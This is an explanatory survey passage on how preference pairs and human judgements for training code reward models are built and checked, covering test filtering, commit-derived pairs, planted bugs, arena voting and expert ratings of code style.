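An independent solution is the most direct remedy. In Chauhan and colleagues' experiment, a copy of the model without the planted misreading wrote programs for the same tasks. Three rounds of training on answers that matched these programs raised the share of correct answers to between 23% and 58% across four runs. These results are an upper bound on the benefit, because the researchers knew that the copy didn't share the error. In practice, nobody knows which misreadings two models have in common.

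Even a correct answer key helps only if the model sometimes gives the right answer. Chauhan and colleagues also trained the model to count from zero when it looked for "the k-th smallest" item. It did so almost every time, so hardly any of its answers matched the correct key, and in one run six rounds of training barely changed this behavior. Similarly, an instruction with no passing program yields no preference pair.

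The training for "at most" also introduced a new error. When n wasn't in the list, the model increasingly counted the next larger number as well. It had almost no chance to learn to avoid this error, since only 4 of the 10,924 practice tasks left n out of the list.

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, used independent solutions to filter tests on a large scale. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 124,000 programming questions and wrote about 20 tests for each. A stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then wrote a solution to each question, and the researchers deleted every test that its solution failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests, which left 87,149 questions and 1.38 million tests.

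In the counting example, checking the tests against a correct solution would remove tests 1 and 2, but checking them against a solution with the same misreading would remove test 3 and keep the wrong tests, 1 and 2. The filter improves the data only to the extent that the second model makes fewer or different mistakes.

Zeng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to generate 16 programs per question. They paired two programs if the better one passed more than 80% of the tests and the other passed some tests, but at least 40 percentage points fewer. They excluded programs that passed no tests because the cause was often a trivial slip, such as a missing package. They then trained a reward model, AceCodeRM, on the resulting 307,509 pairs.

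They tested the filter by having the reward model pick one of 16 programs for each problem in several benchmarks. With programs from Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 47.7% with the filter and 45.2% without it, compared with 40.9% for Llama's single most likely answer. With programs from the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the filter added only one point on average, and the HumanEval score fell slightly.

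Filtering by agreement can also remove the most useful tests. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a case from rStarCoder, a dataset that keeps a problem's tests only if most of 16 generated solutions give the same outputs. The problem is to count certain arrangements of flowers for any n from 3 to 30, but the surviving tests stop at n = 9. A brute-force program passes them all because it explores only roughly 33,000 paths at n = 9, but at n = 30 it would have to explore roughly 10^17, too many to finish in a practical amount of time.

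Zhu and colleagues instead used 24,000 problems with tests that an official solution passes. They collected programs from Qwen3-8B-Base during reinforcement learning, which gave them programs of widely varying quality, and obtained 52,574 pairs. They also added examples in which the rejected program solves a different problem, to train their reward model to check whether the code fits the request.

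CodeScaler compares a reward model trained on data from problems with checked tests with one trained on data from KodCode, where GPT-4o writes both solutions and tests. The comparison supports using checked tests. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 16.0% on a set of Codeforces problems when trained with the first reward model and 11.6% with the second, though the difference on LiveCodeBench was only 0.7 points. In the paper's main result, training with CodeScaler's reward model raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average on four benchmarks from 25.0% to 38.6%, compared with 37.0% when test results supplied the reward directly.

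Unlike Zeng and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues labeled a program as chosen only if it passed every test. They report an average score of 38.6% with this rule and 37.9% with a 70% threshold. But the looser rule did better on two of the four benchmarks and only slightly worse on another, so the evidence for the stricter rule is weak.

Another approach keeps the doubtful tests but gives them different weights. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) holds out one test at a time, ranks the programs by the remaining tests, and checks whether the programs that pass the held-out test rank high. Tests that agree with the ranking get more weight. The paper uses this method to choose among about 200 GPT-3.5-Turbo programs per problem, but a developer could label preference pairs the same way. On HumanEval+, the top-ranked program was correct for 74.4% of problems, compared with 69.5% when every test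 counted equally.

The mathematical guarantee for the basic version requires the tests to favour correct programs on average, which they don't in the counting example. Test 3 would get the lowest possible rating, because the other two tests rank the only program that passes it last. *CoSPlay* (2026) considers only tests that at least one program passes and replaces the one with the fewest passing programs, because that test may share one program's mistake. Tests 2 and 3 each have one passing program, so this method might discard the only correct test.

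### Speed and memory

Running code can label any preference that shows up in a program's behaviour or use of resources, including correctness, speed, memory use and stated constraints such as changing a list in place. It can't label readability, style or the quality of an explanation. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest adding LLM judges for readability and static analysis for security.

To build its speed pairs, CodeDPO takes the program with the highest correctness score, assumes that the tests it passes are correct, and times all the programs on those tests. It then pairs the fastest program with the slowest. In the counting example, CodeDPO would time the programs on the two wrong tests. The published algorithm also gives failing programs a maximum time penalty, so the "slow" program in a pair may just be incorrect.

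Running times also vary from run to run, with the machine and its other workload. Suppose one program takes 100 milliseconds and another takes 105, and each measurement has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. A single run of each program then gives the wrong order about 24% of the time. Averaging five runs of each reduces this to about 6%.

Pairing the fastest program with the slowest makes the problem worse. If 15 programs were equally fast and each measurement had a 5% error, the fastest and slowest would appear about 17% apart on average. The pair would look like a clear preference despite having no real difference to learn. Requiring a large gap and repeating the measurements both help. So does counting processor instructions instead of measuring time, as *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* does. None of these helps if the inputs are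 too small to reveal differences in speed, as with the flower problem's tests.

Zhang, Li and colleagues repeated their final speed measurements five times and counted a program as improved only if it was at least 10% faster. After training, 20–45% of programs improved, and the code ran 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast. On the efficiency benchmark EffiBench, one trained model's programs took 28% less time. They also used 15% less total memory and 5% less peak memory, although the training data had no pairs labelled for memory.

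## How are preference pairs built from commits, revisions and planted bugs?

When developers can't run code to test it, they can still label it from a project's history, with the version after a change as the chosen response and the version before it as the rejected one. Liu and colleagues argue that software tends to improve, so later code is often better than the code it replaced. This argument is stronger if someone other than the programmer reviewed the change before it was merged.

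Some commits turn out to be mistakes. If a programmer adds a cache to a function and later removes it because it returns outdated results, the two commits yield preference pairs that give the same two programs opposite labels. Other commits combine good and bad changes. If a commit makes a loop faster but gives its variables worse names, the chosen response includes the worse names.

Commits that add features are a problem for preference pairs because the old and new versions answer different requests. Suppose a function converts PDF and JPEG files, and a commit adds support for PNG. The old version wasn't a poor answer, because nobody had asked for PNG yet. It fails trivially if the instruction mentions PNG, and the new version seems padded with unrequested code if the instruction doesn't.

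In a similar case, *PROBE* (2026), which builds a benchmark from bug fixes, drops a fix if the requirement behind it didn't exist when the old code was current. It keeps doubtful fixes, because losing a real bug would harm the benchmark more than including a questionable one. Preference datasets have more reason to drop doubtful cases, since public commits are plentiful and a wrong label trains a model to prefer worse code.

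### Rewriting commits into pairs

Liu and colleagues' framework, CodeFavor, trains a model that reads an instruction, a criterion and two programs, then picks the better program instead of scoring each one separately. One of CodeFavor's two sources of training data is a method called Commit-Instruct, which uses Llama3-70B-Instruct to process each commit in three steps:

1. The model explains what changed between the old code and the new.
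2. It decides whether the change clearly improves the code. If not, the commit is out.
3. It writes an instruction, a criterion and shortened versions of both programs that bring out the difference.

The second step removed 8.1% of the 22,469 Python commits, leaving 20,641 samples. The model could answer only that a change was a clear improvement or too minor to count. It could not indicate that the old code was better, though it could discard such a commit by answering no.

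One of the paper's examples is a commit with the message "Fix how we find conversion to use file formats". The project has a method that looks up the right converter for a file. In shortened form, the commit changes this line:

```python
# Before the commit
return {'image/png': conversions.PngToPdf, ...}[source_format]()

# After the commit
return {FileFormats.PNG: conversions.PngToPdf, ...}[source_format]()
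```

The model explained that named constants had replaced text typed directly into the code, which reduces the risk of typing errors and keeps the formats in one place. It judged this a clear gain in maintainability and readability. It then wrote an instruction for a function that finds the conversion method for a given file format. Its criterion was that the code should be readable and maintainable, with the formats defined centrally. The finished pair, again shortened, was:

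```python
# Rejected
def get_conversion(source_format):
    return {'image/png': conversions.PngToPdf, ...}[source_format]

# Chosen
from .file_formats import FileFormats

def get_conversion(source_format):
    return {FileFormats.PNG: conversions.PngToPdf, ...}[source_format]
```

The label fits the criterion, but the pair is missing the surrounding project code. The prompt required self-contained code, yet neither program can run on its own because neither defines `conversions`. The chosen program also imports a `file_formats` module from the original project. A user who gave this instruction to a code LLM wouldn't have that module, and might reasonably prefer the plain text version.

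The criterion may also be wrong, since the commit message begins with "Fix". If the rest of the project passed `FileFormats.PNG` to this method, and that constant isn't the text `image/png`, the old lookup would have failed. The commit would then have fixed a bug that the model couldn't have detected from this one file.

The filter's decisions are also debatable. It rejected a commit as minor even though, without the change, a library can't load for anyone who lacks an optional package. The model also missed that the new code would itself crash in Python 3, because it reads the error's `message` attribute, which Python 3 errors don't have.

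### Having a stronger model revise a draft

CodeFavor's other method, Critic-Evol, builds preference pairs without project history. A weaker model drafts a program, and a stronger "critic" model checks it for a significant weakness. If the critic finds one, it states a criterion and writes an improved version, which becomes the chosen response. Liu and colleagues used Llama3-8B-Instruct for the drafts and Llama3-70B-Instruct as the critic, which they prompted to ignore trivial matters such as missing documentation. The critic accepted 17.9% of the drafts written for 50,661 instructions and revised the rest, which produced 41,595 samples.

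The method assumes that the stronger model's revision is better and never runs the code. In the paper's example, the instruction is to count the words in a text, and it includes a sample sentence ending in "dog." with `dog` as the expected word. The draft splits the text at spaces, so it counts `dog.` with the full stop attached. The critic called the draft correct and replaced its loop with Python's ready-made `Counter`. The revision is shorter, as the criterion required, but it makes the same mistake, so both responses fail the instruction's example.

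Liu and colleagues also tried using one model for both jobs. They trained a judge on each version of the data and measured its average accuracy on pairs that differed in correctness, efficiency or security:

| Draft model | Critic model | Drafts accepted without revision | Trained judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | Llama3 70B | 17.9% | 75.3% |
| Llama3 8B | Llama3 8B | 27.2% | 68.2% |
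| Llama3 70B | Llama3 70B | 21.6% | 73.4% |

They attribute the higher acceptance rates to models' tendency to favour their own output. That may be part of the reason, but the experiment can't separate this tendency from differences in ability. An 8B critic probably misses faults that a 70B critic would detect, and 70B drafts probably have fewer faults. Almost all of the accuracy loss was in efficiency and security, while accuracy on correctness changed by no more than about a point.

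Liu and colleagues include every pair in both orders so that the judge can't learn which position usually holds the better program. They also strip the comments from Critic-Evol samples, because a model's comments can make faulty code look correct.

### The Themis pipeline

Paul and colleagues released a much larger collection, Themis-CodePreference, in May 2026. Its more than 350,000 pairs cover eight programming languages (C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby) and the five Themis criteria. Only a little over a third of the pairs come from commits:

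| Main sources | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub commits | 126,586 | File after the change | File before the change |
| Code-search data | 77,153 | Code that matches the request | Code that nearly matches |
| Planted bugs | 54,969 | Existing solution | Damaged copy |
| Speed and memory data | 38,603 | Program at least five times as efficient | Less efficient program |
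| Synthetic security fixes | 37,690 | Repaired code | Vulnerable code |

The rest come from smaller sets, mostly of contest programs. The fivefold threshold for speed and memory rules out the small random differences that can mislabel pairs when a dataset builder simply times programs. The code-search pairs mainly teach a reward model to judge whether code fits the request rather than how good the code is.

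The commits go through five stages:

1. A database query looks for commits that changed one file in an openly licensed project. It skips merges and commits with uninformative messages such as "wip".
2. Language models suggest search terms for each criterion, such as "memory leak" for memory use and "dead code" for readability. Paul and colleagues train a small classifier for each criterion on commits that match the terms, then use the classifiers to find more.
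3. They keep a commit only if it belongs to a merged pull request and nobody later reverted it. The project must have at least 15 stars (users' bookmarks on GitHub), five contributors and ten reported issues.
4. Several language models rate the change from 1 to 5 on the criterion. Paul and colleagues use the models' consensus to remove changes with several purposes or no clear one.
5. A language model writes an instruction that either version of the file could answer.

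These stages deal with reverted changes directly and with mixed-purpose commits fairly well. The single-file rule helps separate purposes, since a commit that touches ten files often does more than one thing. But it also excludes many careful changes, such as a bug fix committed with a test in another file. The printed query doesn't enforce the rule, because it groups the results by file before counting the files, so every group contains exactly one. Paul and colleagues call this query "streamlined", so they may have run a different one.

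Commits that add new features can still pass the filters. The search terms for functional correctness include "feature" and "enhancement", and the top rating is for a change that makes the code "a must-have feature or addition". A commit that only adds PNG support has a single clear purpose, so the check for mixed purposes wouldn't remove it.

The agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The prompt includes a warning that the commit message may be inaccurate, but it labels the two files as old and new. The models may therefore rate a change highly partly because the labels show which version the programmer kept. Showing the files in random order, without the message, would be a more independent check.

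### Instructions written backwards from the code

Paul and colleagues use a language model to write a plausible instruction for each commit, based on both files. For variety, they have it write in one of five styles: a graduate assignment, a programming contest problem, a search query, a Quora question, or a Stack Overflow question.

The prompt requires an instruction that is equally likely to lead a competent programmer to either version and doesn't hint at the code in either. This prevents a reward model from identifying the preferred version from the wording of the request. For example, if a commit replaces a dense duplicate-removing comprehension with a plain loop, the instruction can ask for a function that removes duplicates in place. It can't ask for code that a beginner could read, because that would favour the loop, so the preference for readable code has to come from the criterion.

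The same rule is hard to apply to bug fixes. If the old version crashes on an empty list, an instruction that mentions empty lists would favour the new version and break the rule. If the instruction leaves them out, the crash is poor practice rather than a failure to do what the user asked. Pairs built this way can teach a model which code is more robust, faster or clearer, but they give it little practice in detecting when a response ignores a stated constraint, because that requires an instruction that favours one response.

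The invented requests are also tidier than real ones. Paul and colleagues discard requests that aren't in English or that have very low probability under a simple language model. Real users write fragments, paste error messages and leave out details, so the probability filter may remove the invented requests that most resemble theirs.

### Training the Themis reward models

Paul and colleagues used the collection to train six reward models, called Themis-RM, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models learn first from more than 110,000 mostly general preferences, such as those for high-scoring over low-scoring answers on technical forums, and then from the code pairs. The input lists one criterion in 65% of the training samples, all the criteria in 20%, and none in 15%, so that the models can also score code when a user doesn't specify a criterion.

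Let r_c be the score of the chosen response and r_r the score of the rejected one, given a criterion p and an instruction x. With one sign corrected, the loss for each pair is

```
loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r) − λ · log P(chosen | p, x) + μ · (r_c + r_r)²
```

The first term is the usual reward-model loss. The second is the SFT loss on the chosen response, which Paul and colleagues include to keep the model from overfitting to quirks of the training pairs. The third penalizes scores far from zero. The constants λ and μ weight the second and third terms.

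The paper's formula puts one minus sign in front of all three terms, which is right for the first two but makes the last one −μ · (r_c + r_r)². Adding 10 to scores of 2 and 1 doesn't change the first term, but it raises the square of their sum from 9 to 529. With the printed sign, this would lower the loss, and the model could lower it without limit by adding ever larger numbers to both scores.

The error is almost certainly in the printed formula, not the training. Paul and colleagues call μ a "reward centering coefficient" and report that values of 0.1 and 0.5 restricted the scores too much and reduced accuracy. Both make sense only if the term is a penalty. Even with the correct sign, the term penalises the sum of the scores, not the size of each. Scores of 50 and −50 would incur no penalty, so the term keeps pairs centred on zero without limiting the gap between them.

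### Damaging a correct program

A bug fix turns bad code into good code, but a dataset builder can also work in the opposite direction by having a language model plant a bug in a program believed to be correct. The original becomes the chosen response and the buggy copy the rejected one. No new instruction is needed because the program already has one, and the two versions are nearly identical apart from the bug.

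Paul and colleagues apply this method to existing collections of instructions and solutions. They prompt for logic errors but also allow small syntax errors. They forbid security flaws, memory leaks, and the addition or removal of features, so these pairs cover only functional correctness.

Take a function that finds the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs[1:]:
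        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Changing `x > best` to `x < best` makes the function return the smallest number. Changing it to `x >= best` looks just as much like a bug, but the function still returns the largest number. A preference pair built from the second change would label one of two equally good programs as worse. *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark that also uses planted bugs, prevents this by requiring that the bug make a given command fail. This check works only on code that can be run, so it gives up one of the main advantages of these methods.

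A more predictable problem is that the model may label its own sabotage:

```python
        if x < best:  # wrong comparison
```

If many rejected responses contain comments like this, a reward model can learn to detect the comments instead of the bugs. It would then do well on new pairs from the same source but fail on real code, where programmers rarely label their bugs in comments.

Paul and colleagues forbid comments, documentation or names that hint at the bug. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) limits each bug to one line, bans new comments on that line and rules out easy errors such as typos. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) also forbids leaving the correct code in a comment. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Code-Preference-Pairs dataset consists of programs with planted bugs, and that its makers removed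 error comments so that the style of a response wouldn't reveal its label.

Real bug fixes can leave similar clues. *Bogus Bugs, Duplicates, and Revealing Comments* (2025) examined Defects4J, a benchmark of bugs in Java projects, and found that in one project, the faulty versions of 7 out of 26 bugs contained comments from the fix. One comment reads "handle years in era BC", which shows where the bug is and what the repair should do. A comment like this makes comparing the two versions much easier than it would be in practice, even if it appears in both and so doesn't reveal which is better.

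Removing comments doesn't make planted bugs realistic. A model may plant mostly a few kinds of bug, such as reversed comparisons, while the faults in a code LLM's own programs often come from misreading the request. The syntax errors that Paul and colleagues allow also have little training value, since a compiler would catch most of them.

### Old code and other people's preferences

All the commits in Themis's training data date from before March 2019, which separates them from the later commits in its benchmark. One advantage of the early cutoff is that people almost certainly wrote the code, because code LLMs weren't yet in common use. But the commits contain no newer language features, such as Python's `match` statement from 2021 or Go's generic types from 2022, and they can contain outdated advice. The harm is hard to estimate, because most of the pairs come from other sources and the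 underlying language models were already trained on newer code.

A bigger concern is that the preferences recorded in commits may differ from those of the model's users. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats decisions on GitHub pull requests as expert verdicts, and votes on Stack Overflow answers as a separate community signal. A maintainer has to work with the code for years and wants it to match the rest of the project, but a user who needs a script for one afternoon may not care about long-term upkeep or consistency.

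Maintainers also have different preferences. *Learning to Commit* (2026) argues that coding agents write poor pull requests partly because they don't know each project's conventions. It has an agent study a project's past commits and keep notes on what it learns. The paper reports that the agent then changed less unnecessary code and, according to an LLM judge, came closer to what the maintainers expected. Themis combines commits from many projects under one readability criterion, so a model trained on them learns something closer to an average of maintainers' preferences.

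How a programmer presents a change may matter too. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that the best predictors of rejection for security-related pull requests from coding agents were title length, description length and the size of the change. These are correlations, and a long description may simply accompany a difficult change.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 717 agent pull requests by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* Only 35.7% of the rejected ones showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were rejected because of how the project organised its work, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. Rejected pull requests would therefore be unreliable as the rejected responses in preference pairs. Themis avoids this problem by comparing the code before and after a merged change. But a merge doesn't guarantee careful review,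 since maintainers typically merged pull requests from two of the agents, Codex and Cursor, with little discussion.

Feedback from the person who made the request avoids many of these problems. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which draws on experience of training coding agents, describes such feedback as particularly valuable because users respond to what the agent did on a real task. Developers mostly extract it from old logs for the next round of training. Unlike public commits, it can only be collected with access to users' conversations with the agent.

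## How are human preferences about code collected, and how reliable are they?

Researchers have collected human preferences about code by paying developers to compare programs, letting the public vote on running programs, logging which suggestions programmers accept as they type, and asking experts to rate differences in style. People spend from a few seconds to nearly eight minutes on a choice, so these methods don't all capture the same kind of judgement.

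### Paying developers to compare programs

Liu and colleagues had 18 software developers label CodePrefBench, their benchmark of 1,364 pairs of programs. Two-thirds of the developers had computer science degrees, and nearly all had programmed for more than two years. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the human answer.

In 1,219 of the pairs, one program passes tests that the other fails, needs fewer processor instructions, or avoids a static analyser's security warning. Liu and colleagues could therefore mark the developers' answers about which program is better as right or wrong.

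Each judgement took 7.8 minutes on average. Judging efficiency or security took about two minutes longer than judging correctness, which developers could check by trying the code. Three judgements per pair take 23.4 minutes, which costs about $6.10 at California's minimum wage. At that rate, labelling a collection as large as Themis's would cost more than $2 million, and experienced programmers usually earn far more than the minimum wage.

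The developers could also call two programs equal. Liu and colleagues gave a tie half a point, which is what a random guess would earn on average:

```
score = share correct + ½ · share tied
```

They report the size of the tie bonus next to each score, so the three possible outcomes can be worked out:

| Quality judged | Score | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Correct when developers chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
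| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% |

The developers scored 59.7% on security, although they picked the wrong side on only 3.4% of the pairs. They called most pairs equally secure, and these ties, which earn half credit, supplied 37 of the 59.7 points. Calling every pair a tie would have scored 50%. When the developers did pick a side on security, they were right 87% of the time, but they probably did so only on the easier pairs, so this doesn't show that they were good at judging security. They made the most outright mistakes on efficiency, where they usually picked a side and were wrong on a fifth of all pairs.

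Liu and colleagues suggest that general programmers lack the specialist knowledge to judge security. That is plausible, but some of the ties may have been correct. GPT-4o repaired programs that an analyser had flagged, and the analyser was run again to confirm that the warning had gone. If the original warning was a false alarm, "equally secure" was the correct answer but still lost half a point.

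Other answers were plainly mistakes. In one security pair, all three developers preferred a program that uses `os.popen` to look up a process by its number. `os.popen` runs its input in the system's command shell, so an attacker who entered `$(rm -rf *)` as the number could delete files. The other program used `subprocess.run` without the shell. In a correctness pair, all three developers overlooked the word "lower-case" in a task that involved counting lower-case letters. Agreement among three people doesn't rule out a shared oversight. Reported confidence didn't help identify these mistakes either, because developers never reported low confidence for any of the three qualities.

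The other 145 pairs record which of two programs developers would rather use, with no outside check. Liu and colleagues started with 309 tasks, had one model write eight solutions to each, and chose the two whose text differed most. They then kept only the pairs on which the three developers had no conflicting preferences, which removed more than half of the tasks.

Three people choosing at random would all agree on a quarter of the pairs, so some of the 145 agreements are probably due to chance. The filter also discards pairs on which competent developers want different things. Even among the remaining pairs, Liu and colleagues found some where each program had its own advantages and the label was only one of several reasonable judgements.

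### Letting the public vote on running programs

Reading unfamiliar code is slow, and people often misjudge what it will do, so Zhuo and colleagues let people use the programs on BigCodeArena. The platform extracts the code from both responses, installs the libraries it needs and runs each program in an isolated environment. Users can also edit the code or ask for changes before they vote. In one example, a user asks for a photo gallery. Both responses look reasonable as text, but only one produces an attractive, working grid of pictures.

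The platform hides the models' names until after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence the choice. It also waits until both models have finished writing and both programs have finished running before showing either. Otherwise users might favour whichever appeared first, and the vote would partly reflect server speed.

The site opened in February 2025 and gathered 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses in five months. Zhuo and colleagues kept a conversation only if it had at least two turns and the code had run, which left 4,731 votes. Only about 1,500 conversations (10.5%) had a single turn, so most of the 9,392 discarded conversations must have been dropped for other reasons, such as code that never ran or a user who never voted.

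The filter may also have changed whose votes counted. To supplement the public, the project recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience and asked each to hold conversations of at least two exchanges. The filter had a similar requirement, so their votes are probably more common among the 4,731 than among the original conversations. The paper credits 15 people with annotation, all of them among its authors, so these volunteers were unusually well informed and motivated.

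To check the votes, two experts with more than five years' experience tried out the programs from 470 conversations and made their own choices without seeing the original votes. One expert agreed with the original voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, while the two experts agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. The experts therefore agreed with the voters about as often as with each other, which is good evidence that the voters weren't clicking at random.

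The check has two weaknesses. First, the agreement calculation may have left out ties and votes of "both bad". The reported kappa values, from 0.61 to 0.72, imply that chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, which is the rate expected with two options, but voters had four. Second, the experts looked at the same running programs as the voters, so an attractive design could sway both groups and raise their agreement without making the votes a better guide to code quality.

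### Recording choices inside the editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected choices from programmers who were going to keep the code, whereas visitors to a voting site may never use the winning program. Its free extension for the editor Visual Studio Code shows two suggested completions, one above the other. The programmer presses Tab to accept the upper one, Shift+Tab to accept the lower one, or ignores both and keeps typing. The extension counts an acceptance as a vote. It waits for both models to respond, as BigCodeArena does, and randomises which suggestion goes on top.

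In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes. The extension had served more than 4.5 million suggestions, so fewer than 1% of them led to a vote. People were less likely to accept either suggestion after a longer wait, so Chi and colleagues chose faster pairs of models more often. This cut the median delay from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

Users took a median of seven seconds to vote after the suggestions appeared. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that users considered both suggestions, which is plausible for a few lines of code. But seven seconds is too short to test the code, and a programmer may accept a suggestion because it will be easy to correct. Chi and colleagues propose that later systems also measure how much of the accepted code users keep, which would help distinguish a good suggestion from a convenient starting point.

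Preferences between models depend heavily on the type of task. Chi and colleagues compared each model's win rates against the others on different kinds of task. They found that 28 of 90 win rates changed by more than 16.6 percentage points between algorithm problems and ordinary website or server code, while only 6 changed that much between Python and all other languages. Part of this contrast may be noise, because algorithm problems made up just 18% of the data, or about 46 votes for each pair of models if spread evenly.

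Preference data collected during real work is also hard to share, because a vote is of little use for training without the surrounding code, which may belong to an employer. Zhuo and colleagues count only 114 publicly released examples from Copilot Arena, compared with 4,731 of their own.

### Who votes, and on what?

The largest collections of votes now belong to Arena, the company formerly called LMArena. *WebDev Arena*, by Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, introduced the company's first site for web applications, where users enter a request and vote between two working results. Willison, in a note of the same title, observed that the site was really a test of React, TypeScript and Tailwind, three popular tools for building web pages.

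Its successor, Code Arena, opened in November 2025. According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, models there work as agents that create, read and edit files, and the site logs every action. Arena (2026) listed 391,241 votes on 90 models by 19 June, more than 80 times the number in BigCodeArena's final set. On 4 December, Arena's board for HTML applications alone had 218,358 votes on 165 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led it by 18 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 53% of contests against the second-place model.

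A large number of votes can separate models that are almost equally popular, but it doesn't show who the voters are or the reasons for their choices. A public site can't easily tell a professional developer from someone trying the site for fun. Voters do have an advantage over paid annotators because they wrote the request themselves and know what they meant.

Users of code arenas mostly ask for visual output. On BigCodeArena, web design accounted for 36.1% of requests and games for another 16.0%, while problem solving made up 22.8% and scientific computing 13.9%. Arena sorted more than 250,000 Code Arena requests into seven overlapping categories, and the most common, at about 29%, was a site or application modelled on an existing one. One user wanted a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows and a working start menu. Business websites, data dashboards and consumer applications are taking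 a growing share of requests, while the share for games and simulations is shrinking. Arena's front page encourages visual requests with suggestions such as a "sleek, modern landing page" and a "beautiful online shop".

Voters also test the results briefly. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which BigCodeArena users tried out a program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less, and a typical session had about six clicks. In one longer example, a user asked for an event planner and first checked that the form accepted a date, a time and a link. The user then called the design "very boring looking" and asked for more emojis, graphics and exciting colours. Both preferences are legitimate, but a user can see a page's colours at once and probably won't notice a security hole or a tangled structure in half a minute. BigCodeArena also tells models to put everything in one file, so its votes can't reflect how well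 a model organises a larger project.

This evidence doesn't prove that appearance decides the votes. An experiment could test that by showing voters two copies of the same program with different styling, or an attractive program with a fault alongside a plain one without it. Until then, the safest interpretation is close to that of Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, which says voters reward an appealing application that works as the user intended. A model trained on these votes is unlikely to learn much about maintainability.

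AI companies still have a reason to care about these votes. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Constantin (2026) reports that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

### Asking experts about matters of taste

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, tried to remove correctness as a factor. They collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs in which both programs should solve the problem but differ in the amount of commenting, modularity (how far the code is divided into separate functions), computational complexity or readability. For commenting and modularity, they had a small model write the opposite version of an existing program. For the other two, they paired human-written programs from public collections.

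Seventy-three people with software engineering backgrounds and computer science degrees were hired through the recruitment site Prolific. To qualify, each had to identify the more commented, more modular or more complex program in all eight test pairs. Three experts then rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B). The scale has no midpoint, so every rating favours one program. The experts spent about 40 seconds on each pair.

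In one pair of functions that generate Fibonacci numbers, version A has a single comment and version B has comments on nearly every step. Two experts rated the pair 1, favouring version A, and the third rated it 5, strongly favouring version B.

Mokhova and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance between two experts' ratings of the same pair. For the Fibonacci ratings, the three distances are 4, 4 and 0, which average 2.67. Across the dataset, the results were:

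| Difference between the programs | Pairs | Average distance between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting | 765 | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 706 | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1,030 | 1.67 |
| Readability | 442 | 1.49 |
| All | 2,944 | 1.74 |

These distances are large for a scale from 0 to 5. If two people picked their ratings at random, with each of the six numbers equally likely, their ratings would differ by 35/18, or about 1.94, on average. The experts' ratings for commenting differed by at least that much.

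But the experts may not have answered at random. Suppose half of them always gave 0 because they dislike comments and the other half always gave 5. Two experts chosen at random would differ by 2.5 on average, more than the random raters, even though each had a steady opinion. The distance alone can't distinguish careless raters from raters split into two camps. Mokhova and colleagues chose not to report standard agreement statistics because they consider these preferences subjective. A better test would be whether each expert, who rated at least about 89 pairs, favoured the same side across the commenting pairs.

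The lower figure for readability may come from how the pairs were chosen. Mokhova and colleagues selected pairs in which the more readable program was also less complex by their formula, so there was less to disagree about.

### Did the labels shape the ratings?

Above each of the two programs, the experts saw a label, such as "Use minimal commenting" or "Use extensive commenting", and a short definition of the quality in question, so they didn't have to discover how the programs differed.

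A label stating how two programs differ prevents people from overlooking the one detail that matters, as developers in Liu and colleagues' study sometimes did. When two people know that one program has more comments and still disagree about which is better, they probably disagree about the value of comments.

However, an expert with 40 seconds can answer from the label without reading the code. Someone who generally dislikes comments might choose "minimal commenting" every time, even for obscure code that needs explaining. The rating would then record their attitude to comments rather than a preference between the two programs. The labels for complexity are also loaded, since few engineers would say they want "more computationally complex code".

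Mokhova and colleagues collected written reasons for some of the milder ratings, and these suggest that the experts didn't simply follow the labels. For one pair of programs that find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, all three experts preferred the version labelled more complex. One explained that it was simpler and easier to read, and that the other version calculated extra values nobody had asked for. The label is debatable, because the "more complex" program does less arithmetic.

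These examples also show that experts didn't judge only the labelled quality. In a pair about complexity, one expert slightly preferred a slow program because its comments were "much more precise". Measuring the labels' effect would require giving the same pairs to a second group without labels. As they stand, the ratings are better evidence of what experts think of commenting or modularity in general than of which program they would pick unprompted.

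### When is disagreement an error?

If a fact can settle a disagreement, someone has made an error. The developers who missed "lower-case" would presumably have changed their answer if someone had pointed it out. No fact can settle the disagreement over the Fibonacci pair, because people can fully understand both versions and still want different amounts of commentary.

Many disagreements are harder to classify. The expert who preferred the slow program for its comments was judging a task that required dynamic programming, a technique that stores intermediate results to avoid repeating work. The slow program didn't use it, and its running time grows exponentially with the length of the input. The expert's preference could reflect a taste for good comments, a mistake in overlooking part of the request, or both.

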